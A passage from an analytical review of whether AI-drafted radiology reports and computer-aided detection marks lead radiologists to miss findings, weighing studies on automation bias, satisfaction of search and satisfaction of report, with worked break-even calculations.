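| Cancer, correctly marked (10 women) | 81% | 90% |
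| Cancer, marks only in the wrong places (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks (9) | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, with marks (12) | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, no marks (18) | 94% | 88% |

Readers with CAD recalled fewer than half as many of the unmarked cancers as readers without it. Experienced readers later judged that six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on film. Excluding those six, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with CAD and 54% without it. The researchers had told the readers to look at the films normally before turning to the software's output, so looking first didn't fully protect them.

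The missing marks may not explain the whole difference. The researchers could not assign readers to the groups at random, because they only thought of the second group after seeing the first group's results. The CAD group also recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers, which trust in missing marks cannot explain. That group may have been less willing to recall patients in general. If this reluctance accounts for the 9-point gap on correctly marked cancers (which was not statistically significant), the missing marks would explain about 16 of the 25 points on unmarked cancers.

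The row for cancers with marks only in the wrong places probably understates the harm of those marks. Alberdi and colleagues scored the decision about each woman, not the location the reader suspected, so a reader who recalled a woman because of a false mark counted as correct even if they never saw the cancer.

Alberdi and colleagues suggest that missing marks could have misled the readers in two ways. The readers may have searched the unmarked films less thoroughly, or they may have noticed something doubtful and dismissed it because the software hadn't marked it. Data from an earlier trial with the same software fit the second explanation. Readers who had been unsure about a healthy woman when reading without CAD tended to judge her more correctly with it, perhaps because the lack of marks reassured them. A radiologist with an AI draft might likewise see the 9 mm nodule, notice that the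 draft doesn't mention it and decide that it is a blood vessel. Searching longer would not help that radiologist, who has already seen the nodule.

In the later paper *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) argued that "complacency" is too simple a name for all this. They point out that examining false marks leaves less time for searching, even for a reader who doesn't trust the software at all. Similarly, a radiologist might spend so long deleting fabrications from a draft that the search suffers.

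Later experiments produced the same main result. *The message matters*, a study of how the wording of CAD recommendations affects cancer detection, summarises several experiments in which correct cues reduced the number of missed cancers. When a cue failed to highlight the cancer, or highlighted the wrong area, people missed more cancers than they did without CAD.

### What makes readers defer

The best-known recent figures concern wrong advice rather than missing findings. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 40 mammograms, each with a BI-RADS category (the standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks) that supposedly came from an AI system. They had deliberately made 12 of the categories wrong. According to Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7%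 to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists when the suggestion was wrong, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

These are large effects, but the radiologists were shown a wrong category and could correct it by regrading what they saw. They did not have to find anything the AI had left out. The experiment is therefore better evidence about whether radiologists correct a draft's false statements than about whether they notice its omissions, and the results count against the expectation that they will catch whatever a draft states wrongly.

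Experience helped in that experiment and in a study by Jiyoung Song and colleagues, which AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reported in August 2026. Ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases with suggestions and reasons from a language model. Higher expertise roughly halved the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion (odds ratio 0.54). Better-written reasons raised those odds by 71%, although they also made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions. In one case, four of five readers accepted the model's wrong but persuasively described diagnosis of synovial sarcoma, a rare cancer. An invented fracture with a precise location and a plausible description may be similarly hard to dismiss. A silent omission comes with no description or reasons, so the quality of the writing could matter only by making the whole draft look competent.

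Expertise does not necessarily protect against omissions. Roy and colleagues cite an analysis of CAD in which the software raised the detection rate of the readers who were worst at telling cancers from healthy tissue by 1.6 percentage points, and lowered that of the six best readers by 14.5. One possible reason is that the best readers would find more of the unmarked cancers on their own, so they have more detections to lose when a mark is missing. The lack of a mark can't hurt the performance of a reader who would have missed the cancer anyway.

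Whether advice is labeled as coming from an AI or a person may matter less than one would expect. Roy and colleagues also describe an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers attributed some of it to an AI. Wrong advice made clinicians less accurate under either label. If the same holds for drafts, a resident's preliminary report could mislead the reviewing radiologist about as much as an AI model's.

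Teaching doctors about AI does not seem to be enough to stop them from following its mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which physicians with AI-literacy training still followed erroneous advice. It also reviews reader experiments, including one that tracked eye movements, in which accuracy fell when the AI was wrong or missed a cancer. Sánchez cautions that the evidence of harm comes from single or weakly designed studies and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is. Working quickly probably makes the problem worse. Geis and colleagues warn that radiologists who decide quickly are more likely to overlook an AI tool's failures, though this is their professional judgement, not an experimental result.

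### Rejected marks and reasonable trust

Readers often ignore a machine's output. In *Observer training for computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in chest radiography*, readers accepted few of the software's false marks. In *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation* (2018), people searched simulated baggage with an aid that tended either to miss targets or to raise false alarms. There was no general difference between the effects of the two kinds of error on their accuracy or speed.

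The baggage result is hard to reconcile with the view that a machine's misses are always more harmful than its false alarms. The rejected marks are less of a problem, because line-by-line checking predicts that readers will examine each mark and reject the bad ones. A reader can also distrust the marks and still trust their absence. The mammography software placed about two marks per case, mostly in places without cancer, so a mark was weak evidence of cancer, but a film with no marks was unusual. In the earlier trial, each set of 60 cases had between six and 11 unmarked healthy women and only one or two unmarked cancers, so readers who learned from those sets that an unmarked film was probably normal were right. The later set contained nine cancers among 27 unmarked women, and nobody had warned the readers of the change.

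This raises the objection, which Alberdi and colleagues considered, that relying on missing marks can be rational. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 chest CTs contain a nodule, and that AI-drafted reports mention 80 of those nodules and omit 20. Suppose the drafts also report a nodule in 90 of the 900 scans without one. That leaves 830 drafts that mention no nodule, of which 20 are wrong. The chance of a nodule is therefore 2.4% when the draft doesn't mention one, compared with 10% across all the scans, so a radiologist is right to expect fewer nodules in those scans.

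If radiologists without drafts find 60 of the 100 nodules, they would find about 12 of the 20 that the draft omits. If the draft makes them search so much less carefully that they find only six of those 20, they still report 86 nodules, the 80 in the draft and six of their own, compared with 60 without it. The draft therefore helps 32 patients, whose nodules they would have missed without it, and harms six.

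The balance depends on how good the draft is. If *s* is the share of nodules that the draft reports, *r* the share of omitted nodules that radiologists still find, and *u* the share that they find without a draft, the draft does net good when

*s* + (1 − *s*) × *r* > *u*.

With *r* at 0.3 and *u* at 0.6, a draft breaks even when it reports 43% of the nodules. If it reports fewer, radiologists would do better with an empty field. The formula treats all nodules as equally hard to see and assumes that radiologists keep every true nodule in the draft. In the mammogram study, readers without CAD recalled 90% of the cancers that the software had marked correctly and 46% of those it had left unmarked, so the cancers the software missed were harder for people too. If the same is true of nodules, a draft mostly supplies findings the radiologist would have made anyway, and its benefit is smaller than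 the 32 patients in the example.

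## The view that drafts do not add missed findings overall

Radiologists also miss findings when they write reports from scratch. Defenders of drafts can argue that signed reports omit fewer findings overall when radiologists start from a draft, even if they sometimes repeat its omissions, because the draft also lists findings they would have overlooked. Several studies of radiologists working with drafts support this argument, but only weakly, because most were small and nearly all measured overall report quality rather than missed findings specifically.

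### How a draft can hide findings and still help

The nodule calculation in the previous section assumed that radiologists keep every true finding in the draft, but in practice they will sometimes delete one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that radiologists without a draft miss 20% of findings, that the draft omits 15%, and that radiologists with the draft miss 50% of what it omits and 5% of what it lists. For 2,000 findings, these rates give the following results.

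| | Findings | Share missed | Number missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a draft | 2,000 | 20% | 400 |
| With a draft, findings it lists | 1,700 | 5% | 85 |
| With a draft, findings it omits | 300 | 50% | 150 |
| With a draft, total | 2,000 | 11.75% | 235 |

The draft prevents 165 misses, but nearly two thirds of the remaining misses are findings it left out. Someone who examined only the errors in signed reports might therefore wrongly conclude that the draft was doing harm.

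Let *m* be the share of findings that radiologists miss without a draft, *o* the share that the draft omits, *a* the share of omitted findings that radiologists with the draft miss, and *b* the share of listed findings that they miss. The draft reduces the total when

*o* × *a* + (1 − *o*) × *b* < *m*,

and it breaks even when *o* = (*m* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*). Here that is 0.15 / 0.45, so the draft stops helping once it omits a third of the findings.

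The break-even point depends heavily on the inputs. If radiologists miss only 10% of findings without a draft, a draft that omits more than 11% makes them miss more. If they miss 20% on their own but 80% of the findings a draft omits, the break-even point is 20%. The same draft could therefore help an inexperienced resident but cause an expert in the same department to miss more findings.

A draft can also do harm while lowering the total number of missed findings. Suppose the 300 findings omitted from the draft are harder than average, and radiologists without a draft would miss 40% of them, or 120. With the draft they miss 150, which is 30 more. Among the other 1,700 findings, the draft cuts misses from 280 to 85, which is 195 fewer. Most patients would be better off, but the total gives every finding equal weight. If the 30 extra misses are mostly early cancers and the 195 avoided misses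 are mostly harmless kidney cysts, the draft has done more harm than good.

### How much real drafts omit

The best available comparison suggests that chest X-ray drafts omit findings about as often as radiologists do. The systematic review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a large study in which readers found a missing finding in 18.5% of their 8,580 evaluations of AI drafts and 17.8% of their evaluations of radiologists' reports. These are shares of evaluations, several of which cover the same report or case, so they can't simply replace the invented 15% and 20%. The review also gives false positives as 11.3% for the drafts and 9.7% for the radiologists, but the count printed beside the 11.3% works out to 17.8%, so either the count or the percentage must be wrong.

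A draft that misses as many findings as a radiologist can still help if the two miss different ones. If both miss 20% of findings and the radiologist catches half of the draft's omissions, the share missed falls to 14%. If the radiologist catches none of them, because both overlook the same faint nodules, it rises to 24%.

Huang and colleagues built an alert system on their AI drafts and ran it in live use on 97,651 X-rays. In 33 of these, the radiologist's final report described an unexpected pneumothorax serious enough to call the treating team about. The system flagged 24. In the other nine, the draft wrongly stated that there was no significant pneumothorax, although radiologists had called eight of them small, suspected or uncertain. The omission rate was therefore 27%, not far below the break-even point in the invented example. The true rate could be higher, because the count leaves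 out any pneumothorax that the radiologist also missed.

The same test also produced an example of what drafts can add. An emergency department discharged a patient after a preliminary reading missed a large pneumothorax, then called the patient back six hours later, after a senior radiologist re-read the X-ray. The system had identified the case, but nobody saw its alerts because it was running silently.

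### Readers who found more with a draft

Some of the most detailed results in favour of drafts come from Eun Kyoung Hong and colleagues, who gave five radiologists 758 chest X-rays from a public collection. The radiologists first wrote reports without AI, then in a later session edited drafts from a model made by the Seoul company Soombit.ai. Average reading time fell from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Study*. An analysis of 258 of the X-rays also measured sensitivity, the share of real abnormalities that the reports mentioned.

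| Abnormality | Sensitivity without drafts | Sensitivity with drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity (any abnormal white area) | 28.8% | 51.3% |
| Consolidation | 56.8% | 74.7% |
| Lesions of the pleura (the lining around the lungs) | 77.7% | 87.4% |
| Widened mediastinum (the middle of the chest) | 84.3% | 90.8% |
| Lung nodules | 86.7% | 80.0%, possibly for the software alone |

The gains were largest for abnormalities that the radiologists had often left out, as one would expect if the draft was reminding them. The overall gain does not extend to nodules, although it isn't clear from Diagnostic Imaging whether the 80% sensitivity for nodules is that of radiologists working with drafts or of the drafts themselves. If it is the radiologists' sensitivity, the drafts made them worse at finding nodules. If it is the drafts' sensitivity, they omitted 20% of the nodules, while radiologists alone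 missed 13.3%. Putting those two figures into the formula, and keeping the invented 50% and 5%, gives a miss rate of 14%, slightly worse than having no draft.

The drafts also made the radiologists' performance more alike. Sensitivity across the five ranged from 54.2% to 80.7% without drafts and from 71.1% to 80.8% with them. The weakest reader must have gained at least 16.9 points, while the top of the range barely moved. The highest specificity (the share of normal cases correctly read as normal) fell from 93.4% to 87.3%, so the reader who had been most specific began to report more findings that weren't there. Both changes fit the point about the inexperienced resident and the expert.

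One X-ray shows how a draft can replace one finding with another. Three of the five radiologists originally reported a nodule. The draft described "scattered pulmonary granulomatous calcifications", which are usually harmless scars, and afterwards four radiologists reported calcifications and only one still reported the nodule. Perhaps the draft was right and the nodule was one of the scars. If it was wrong, a count of omissions might miss the error, because the draft did mention something in the lungs.

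These comparisons are all weaker because every radiologist worked without drafts first, so any improvement from practice or from having seen the images before would make the drafts look more helpful. Radiologists also responded differently to the drafts. Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports* notes that one reader, who was sceptical of the AI throughout, became slower with them.

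Radiologists may become less sceptical of drafts over time. In another experiment by Hong and colleagues, which Radiology Business covered in September 2025 (*Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*), five radiologists read 756 chest X-rays with drafts from a different model. During the experiment, the share of drafts they accepted unchanged rose from 54.6% to 60.2%, and reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds. They may have learned which drafts were safe to accept, or they may have started checking less. The researchers caution that accepting more drafts did not necessarily affect the accuracy of the final reports. If radiologists do check less as they get used to drafts, the 50% in the invented example would rise over time, and a short study would make the drafts look better than they are.

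Drafts have been tested less on CT. In the most informative test, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Astra*, had three junior and three mid-level radiologists report chest and abdominal CTs with and without an AI draft. Two senior radiologists scored the reports without knowing which had started from a draft. For abdominal CT, completeness rose by about 11% and accuracy by about 9% in both groups. Reporting time fell by only 16% for the juniors and 6% for the mid-level radiologists, probably because they had more suggested findings to check. Chest CTs were reported about 30% faster, and those reports also improved in completeness and accuracy.

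The drafts in that experiment were unusual because they mainly listed abnormalities. Wang and colleagues had removed statements of normality from the model's training reports, and the radiologists finished each report with their own templates. When such a draft misses a finding, it usually just doesn't mention it, but a radiologist could still introduce a false normal statement by pasting in a template that described the lungs as clear. The model also tended to leave out findings more than invent them. In a separate test on 18 chest abnormalities, it had higher precision and lower recall than the image classifier it was compared with, so the findings it reported were more often correct, but it missed more of the abnormalities that were present.

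Even so, the radiologists and the model seem to have made up for each other's gaps. In the case that Wang and colleagues illustrate, the model missed a tracheal diverticulum (a small pouch in the windpipe), the radiologist alone missed a tiny lung nodule, and their joint report covered nearly everything. Wang and colleagues say that drafts let radiologists move some of their effort from searching to verifying. This helps if the draft is fairly complete, but it is also the change that worries critics. The Aachen readers also made fewer eye movements when software filled in their form. Wang and colleagues include small kidney cysts and hardening of the aorta among the abdominal findings that are easy to miss, so part of the gain in completeness may matter little to patients. The experiment also included no senior radiologists, who have the least to gain from drafts.

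*First Evaluation of AI-Assisted Preliminary Report Drafting in Abdomen–Pelvis CT*, by Rajpurkar, Jindal and colleagues, found a larger improvement but used a weaker reference standard. Seven radiologists each read 50 scans with at least one urgent abnormality, switching between drafts and unaided work every five cases. They reported 86% of the urgent findings in the reference standard with drafts, compared with 63% without. Agreement on absent findings was nearly the same (98% with drafts and 97% without), so the drafts led to few extra false alarms.

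However, the reference standard was the consensus of the other readers' reports, and some of those readers had probably worked from the same draft. If the draft omits an inflamed appendix and most readers follow it, the consensus will record a normal appendix, and a radiologist who signs the incomplete draft will count as correct. But a finding that the draft lists will probably appear in several reports and enter the consensus. This method tends to hide the omissions in dispute and could exaggerate the benefit of even a poor draft. The first author also co-founded the draft's developer, a2z Radiology AI, and works there.

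A prospective trial in three Chinese hospitals avoided the problem of session order by having different radiologists read the same patients. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Bench to Bedside*, randomly assigned six junior radiologists to work with or without AI drafts. For each of 297 patients, one radiologist from each group reported the chest X-rays. Reports written with drafts scored 4.37 out of 5 for quality, against 4.11 for those written without, and took 18.5% less time. With only three radiologists in each group, one exceptionally good or bad reader could produce much of that difference.

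The radiologists with drafts diagnosed pneumonia in 55.2% of patients, and those without drafts in 36.4%. The patients were the same, so the gap must come from the readers or the drafts. Bai and colleagues think the draft made junior radiologists confident enough to turn a "possible" diagnosis into a definite one. In the 2015 satisfaction-of-search experiment, by contrast, an added nodule made readers more reluctant to report other abnormalities. But a higher rate of pneumonia diagnoses is only an improvement if the patients had pneumonia. The researchers set the size of the trial to detect a difference in quality scores, and they do not give separate counts of missed and invented findings.

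### Studies that found no difference

The experiment by Acosta and colleagues comes closest to testing a draft with known errors. One qualified radiologist and two residents reported 20 chest CTs, each using an AI-style draft for half the scans and a normal template for the rest. GPT-4 wrote the drafts by inserting findings from the original reports into the template, and in half the cases it planted one to three errors, such as false or missing findings. An independent radiologist then checked the signed reports for clinically significant errors and found 0.27 per report with drafts and 0.38 with the template, a difference that was not statistically significant. Median reporting time fell from 573 seconds with the template to 435 with drafts.

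This result is not evidence that drafts are safe. The averages correspond to about eight errors in 30 reports with drafts and 11 errors in 29 reports without. Assuming the errors are independent, the data are compatible with anything from about 70% fewer errors with drafts to 75% more. The comparison between drafts with and without planted errors used even fewer reports, and the researchers acknowledge that their sample was too small for it.

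The software's highlighting may also have drawn radiologists' attention away from omissions. It marked any text that described an abnormality, whether or not it was true. In the running example, it would have highlighted the invented rib fracture, while "No consolidation or mass" would have looked like every other normal line. The study does not break down the surviving errors by type, so it is impossible to tell whether this happened.

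Both groups also started from pre-filled text. If a normal template causes radiologists to leave false normal statements in place, it would do so in the comparison group too, and the experiment could not detect the harm. The experiment therefore compared one kind of draft with another, which is useful for a department that already uses templates but provides little evidence about unaided reading. The drafts were also probably better than real ones because they drew on a radiologist's report of the same scan. Four of the seven authors worked part-time for a2z Radiology AI.

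The largest study, by Huang and colleagues, used real drafts in ordinary practice. It compared 11,980 X-ray reports written with drafts against 11,980 that the same radiologists had written before they had the model. Mean reporting time fell from 189 to 160 seconds, with no similar change among radiologists who did not use the model. Other radiologists, who did not know which reports had started as drafts, reviewed 400 from each period and found no significant difference in clinical accuracy (p = 0.41).

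The study was not randomised. The two sets of reports described different patients, and the radiologists could choose whether to use the draft, so they may have used it more often when it looked good. The reviewers agreed unanimously on accuracy for only 61% of reports, and this disagreement makes a modest difference harder to detect. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not compare an edited draft with an independent report of the same X-ray, and suggest having two radiologists read each image.

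They also counted addenda, the corrections that radiologists attach to reports after signing them. There were 16 before the drafts and 17 with them, or 0.13% and 0.14%. With so few events, the true rate could have doubled without the study detecting it. More importantly, a missed nodule leads to an addendum only if someone later notices it, so addenda are a particularly poor measure of omissions.

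Software that fills in a form may not reduce completeness either. Jorg and colleagues compared free text, a structured form filled in by the radiologist and the same form filled in by AI, using 60 chest X-rays. Ratings of completeness and correctness did not differ significantly between the two forms, and both scored higher than free text. The AI-filled form took 67 seconds, compared with about 86 for each of the others. The forms' higher scores suggest that a list of fields can remind a radiologist to consider things, although raters may also have given credit for normal statements that free-text reports omit.

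The most often cited evidence on ordinary templates is about a different question. Hawkins and colleagues' 2012 study compared reports that opened with standard text to reports that opened with an empty field, over two weeks of routine work. *Structured reporting in radiology* summarises the result as showing that pre-filled reports alone change neither the error rate nor the dictation time. This result is weaker support for the view that templates are harmless than it seems, because of what the study counted as an error and what its templates contained.

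According to AuntMinnie's *structured radiology reports reduce error rate*, the pre-filled parts of those early templates were details of the patient and the examination, and the radiologist still had to dictate the content, so there was little opportunity to leave a false "no nodule" in the report. The errors were largely slips of language. In a later comparison, *Creation and Implementation of Department-Wide Structured Reports* (Hawkins, Hall and colleagues, 2014), two radiologists looked for errors by checking each report's text against the recording of its dictation. If a radiologist never noticed or mentioned a nodule, the text and the recording would still match. Fewer errors of this kind would be welcome, but they have almost nothing to do with missed findings.

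### What the totals leave out

Among these studies, only Huang and colleagues compare surviving errors by type. Their reviewers marked each problem as an omission, extraneous content or an error of context, and none of the three differed between reports with and without drafts. This is the most direct support for the view that drafts do not add omissions, but it comes from plain X-rays, where there is much less to search than in a CT, and from 400 reports in each group, only some of which would have contained an omission.

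Radiologists' own impressions can't show whether drafts add missed findings. *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) reports that editable AI drafts halved the average time for a CT, from 26.25 to 13.13 minutes, and that readers felt more confident in their decisions. The readers also said they had missed nothing in their own review of each scan, but a radiologist who had unknowingly overlooked a nodule would say the same. The developers rightly describe these results as preliminary perceptions and say that accuracy and safety need a separate evaluation.

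Measuring the harm directly would take a much larger study than measuring the overall benefit. With the invented numbers, researchers would need about 300 findings in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall in total misses from 20% to 11.75%. To have the same chance of detecting the rise in misses from 40% to 50% among findings that the draft omits, they would need about 380 omitted findings in each group. Since the draft omits only 15% of findings, each group would need roughly 2,600 findings in total, and more in practice because findings from the same scan or reader are not independent. A study large enough to show that drafts help overall can therefore be far too small to show that they cause readers to miss a few of the most important findings.

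## Does a finding supplied by a draft act like one the reader found?

The view that a listed finding cuts the search short holds only if a finding supplied by a draft has the same effect as one the radiologist found. If it doesn't, radiologists who miss the omitted nodule must do so for some other reason, and trust in the draft is the obvious candidate.

### Why being told might help or hurt

The depletion account gives a reason to think that being told of a finding helps, since a draft spares the radiologist some of the work of locating, naming and dictating the effusion. Besides the experiment in which a found T disappeared from the screen, Adamo and colleagues review one in which the search ended as soon as someone found a T, and the same display returned a few trials later without that T. People then found the remaining T as often as a T that had been alone from the start.

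A line about the effusion in the draft might also let the radiologist stop thinking about it. But the effusion is still in the images, and the radiologist has to check the line against them, so a draft reproduces only part of what helped in those experiments.

A finding supplied by a draft could also lead to more missed findings than one the radiologist found. A radiologist working without a draft has usually searched some of the scan before finding a small effusion, whereas a draft can supply that possible explanation for the patient's symptoms before the search begins. The draft may also list findings the radiologist would have overlooked, which can add to the effect.

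### When software points out the nodule

The closest experiments used CAD marks. Berbaum, Caldwell and colleagues (2007), in *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search*, tested whether error-free marks would eliminate satisfaction of search. Sixteen readers looked at 57 chest X-rays twice, once with a simulated nodule and once without. Half of the X-rays also had a native abnormality. A white dot on the answer sheet showed the position of each simulated nodule. Readers accepted or rejected the dot and then described anything else they saw, much like checking one line of a draft before moving on.

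The marks did not eliminate satisfaction of search. The ROC area for native abnormalities was 0.68 without the nodule and 0.65 with it, a small loss that did not differ significantly from the loss in earlier experiments without marks (p = 0.52). Readers reported more nodules than in the original experiment (49 against 43), so they were using the marks. They also seemed more reluctant to report other abnormalities (p = 0.052), and Berbaum and colleagues think the readers may have searched less for them.

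This is the best evidence that a supplied finding acts like one the reader found. It isn't strong, because the readers without marks came from earlier experiments and the test for the drop in accuracy was one-tailed. An experiment with 16 readers could also miss a moderate difference between marked and unmarked nodules in either direction.

A later experiment by the same research group, on CT, points the other way. In *Multiple diagnostic task performance in CT examination of the chest* (Schartz, Berbaum and colleagues, 2013), 15 residents and fellows read 51 chest CTs, 24 of which had subtle nodules. They read the scans with and without other abnormalities present, and later reread those with other abnormalities after simulated CAD marks had been added to the nodules. The marks made readers faster and much more accurate at finding nodules, and did not worsen their detection of the other,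 unmarked abnormalities. On this evidence, a draft that lists the nodules but omits another abnormality would not make readers more likely to miss it.

The two experiments made different comparisons. Berbaum and colleagues compared X-rays with a marked nodule to X-rays with no nodule, whereas the CT experiment compared marked and unmarked nodules in the same scans. Both results are therefore compatible with the idea that a nodule distracts readers to some degree and that marking it makes no further difference. The CT readers had also seen the scans before the marks appeared, and this practice could have hidden a modest harmful effect of marking.

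Schartz and colleagues found no satisfaction of search even without marks. The other abnormalities did not make readers worse at finding nodules, perhaps because readers found so few nodules in any case. Their accuracy improved substantially in a separate session where they looked only for nodules and no other abnormalities were present. This supports the hopeful argument about drafts, since a radiologist who leaves the obvious findings to the draft might search for nodules with the same concentration. But those readers knew what to look for, and a radiologist doesn't know what a draft has left out.

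In a third experiment, led by Trafton Drew at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, participants with CAD concentrated on the marked areas and spent less time searching elsewhere, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Computer-aided detection could hinder image interpretation*. Drew and his co-authors concluded that CAD can "engender a sense of certainty" that leaves the search incomplete. This fits the view that a supplied finding leads readers to end their search early, but trust in the software would explain it equally well.

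### What a list adds to an abnormality the reader would see anyway

Adamo and colleagues use the term "mere presence effect" for the possibility that one target makes another harder to find even before the person has found the first. A draft can't add to that effect, because a large effusion, for example, is in the images whether or not the draft lists it. The draft can only add the consequences of knowing about the effusion, and only for radiologists who would otherwise have missed it or noticed it later.

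The forest experiment gives a rough idea of how little a supplied finding may add to the loss. Radiologists found the easy face in 94.4% of the scenes that also had a hard one, and their detection of the hard face was 18.5 points lower than when it was alone. If the whole loss came from scenes in which they had found the easy face, finding it lowered detection of the hard one by about 20 points. Pointing out the easy face every time would have extended that loss only to the remaining 5.6% of scenes, and average detection would have dropped by about one more point. If radiologists would find the listed abnormality only half of the time on their own, the same calculation gives a drop of 10 points.

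This changes the earlier prediction about which drafts do the most harm. Obvious findings interfere most with the search for subtle ones, but they would do so without a draft. The harm that a draft adds should come mainly from fabrications and from true findings that the radiologist would have overlooked. Those true findings also make the report more complete, whereas a fabrication that the radiologist believes has no benefit.

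The sum leaves out timing. A draft shows from the start an effusion that the radiologist would otherwise have noticed after 20 seconds, and those 20 seconds might have been the most careful part of the search. Neither CAD experiment can show whether this matters, because neither compared marks shown at the start with marks shown later.

### Expecting something more

People stop searching partly because they believe nothing is left to find. In the experiment that Adamo and colleagues describe, searchers who expected a second target kept looking for longer. But this was a correlation between people, so it doesn't prove that changing someone's expectation would change how long they search. Persistent people may be more inclined to think that there is more to find.

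If expectation matters, a draft could affect it more than finding an abnormality does. A radiologist who finds an effusion unaided has learned nothing about the rest of the scan, whereas a draft that reports one usually also covers everything else, with lines such as "No consolidation or mass". Those lines, which imply that there is nothing more to expect, may be what shortens the search, rather than the reported effusion, and a normal template contains them too.

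Better drafts could lead radiologists to miss a larger share of the omissions that remain. Adamo and colleagues cite evidence that people miss more second targets when few images contain one, and omissions become rarer as a model improves. They are already rare in the invented example of 1,000 chest CTs, where only 2.4% of the drafts that reported no nodule were wrong. Patients could still be better off overall, because there would be fewer omissions to notice.

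### Satisfaction of report

Radiologists had a name for relying on someone else's text before AI could draft reports. In *Fool me twice*, Kim and Mansfield (2014) reviewed the records of patients with delayed diagnoses and found that radiologists often repeated an error over several examinations. One of their error categories is satisfaction of report, in which a radiologist misses a finding by relying too much on the report of an earlier examination. For example, if last year's report listed an effusion but omitted a nodule, this year's report may do the same.

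Satisfaction of search and satisfaction of report have different causes. The first requires that the reader has already found an abnormality, while the second requires only that the reader believes a report, even one that lists no findings. An AI draft describes the current images, so the radiologist has more reason to rely on it than on last year's report.

It is hard to tell from patient records how often an earlier report caused a miss, because some nodules are so faint that several radiologists would miss them independently. Suppose radiologists miss 80% of 100 faint nodules and 10% of 100 plain ones. One radiologist misses 80 faint nodules and 10 plain ones. A second radiologist who has never seen the first report misses 64 of those 80 and one of those 10. The second radiologist therefore repeats 72% of the first one's misses, though the overall miss rate is only 45%. Someone reading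 the records might wrongly attribute the repeated misses to the earlier report.

The categories of error also overlap. Kim and Mansfield attributed 42% of errors to under-reading, or failure to detect the lesion, according to *Role of AI in diagnostic imaging error reduction*, a veterinary imaging paper by Burti, Zotti and Banzato (2024). A radiologist who trusts an earlier report and overlooks a nodule has also failed to detect it, so the size of each category depends on what the reviewers could infer about why the radiologist made the error.

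Burti and colleagues repeat the advice that radiologists should read earlier reports only after interpreting the new images. They also expect AI to reduce satisfaction of report, since the software has no access to earlier reports. That holds if the radiologist sees the software's independent findings only after interpreting the images, but a pre-filled draft gives the radiologist a new report to rely on. If the draft omits a nodule and the radiologist signs it without adding the nodule, it becomes the earlier report at the next examination.

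There is little direct evidence on whether AI makes satisfaction of report more common. In *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, a review of breast imaging, Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026) list automation bias among the biases that evidence suggests AI influences, and satisfaction of report among those where the influence is only theoretical. Their example of automation bias is a radiologist who misses a small mass by quickly signing a mammogram as negative because the software flagged nothing. If the software had written "no mass" in a draft, the same mistake would be satisfaction of report. The evidence on automation bias therefore probably applies to drafts, even though few studies have used the term satisfaction of report.

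### Where the Aachen readers looked

The Aachen gaze study is the only one of these experiments in which readers worked from a pre-filled report. Khoobi and colleagues had eight readers each report the same 35 bedside chest X-rays in three sessions, at least two weeks apart. The four less experienced readers were two students and two residents who had not finished their X-ray training, and the other four were residents who had finished it. The table shows how many seconds per X-ray their eyes rested on the image and on the report, and how well they agreed with the expert panel.

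| | Free text | Empty form | AI-filled form |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Less experienced readers** | | | |
| Time on the X-ray | 28.4 | 16.5 | 8.8 |
| Time on the report | 13.6 | 5.8 | 3.1 |
| Agreement (kappa) | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| **More experienced readers** | | | |
| Time on the X-ray | 8.1 | 6.1 | 6.5 |
| Time on the report | 9.2 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| Agreement (kappa) | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

If a listed finding cuts the search short, gaze should change mainly between the second and third columns, because the empty form lists no findings. This didn't happen for the more experienced readers, who looked at the X-ray for about six seconds with either form. The less experienced readers spent nearly half as long on the X-ray once the software had filled in the form, as predicted, but with only four readers the difference between the two forms was not statistically significant. The drop also came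 in the last session, when they were seeing the X-rays for the third time.

The form seems to have influenced where readers looked. Whether it was AI-filled or empty, they concentrated on the middle and lower parts of the lungs, the areas its eight items cover, and paid less attention to the tops of the lungs and to structures outside the lungs and heart. A nodule at the top of a lung would have been easier to miss with the AI-filled form, but probably also with the empty one. The heatmaps that show this have separate colour scales, so they can't show how much less attention those areas received.

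The less experienced readers gained the most from the AI suggestions and caught up with the others. Since neither group matched the network, readers must have overruled some of its correct suggestions. The researchers had told them the model was a work in progress, and six of the eight said they had little trust in it. Readers might trust a commercial product more if a hospital has approved it, and they might check less carefully for its omissions. Khoobi and colleagues planted no errors in the form, so their study can't show how readers treat an omission.

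### One nodule, four starting points

A single experiment could distinguish between the views. Four groups of radiologists would read the same chest CT, which shows a small effusion and a 9 mm nodule. The first group would start with an empty report field. The second would get a draft that describes everything as normal, the third would get the same draft with the effusion correctly listed, and the fourth would get the all-normal draft with an invented rib fracture added. None of the drafts would mention the nodule, and all three would have the same line about the lungs. Because every group sees the same images, the effusion's presence alone couldn't explain a difference between groups. The effusion should be one that radiologists often overlook, since listing an obvious one would add almost nothing.

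| View | Share of radiologists who miss the nodule, lowest first |
|---|---|
| A listed finding cuts the search short | Empty field = all-normal draft < invented fracture ≤ true effusion |
| Readers trust the draft | Empty field < invented fracture ≤ all-normal draft ≤ true effusion |
| Drafts do not add missed findings overall | No fixed order |

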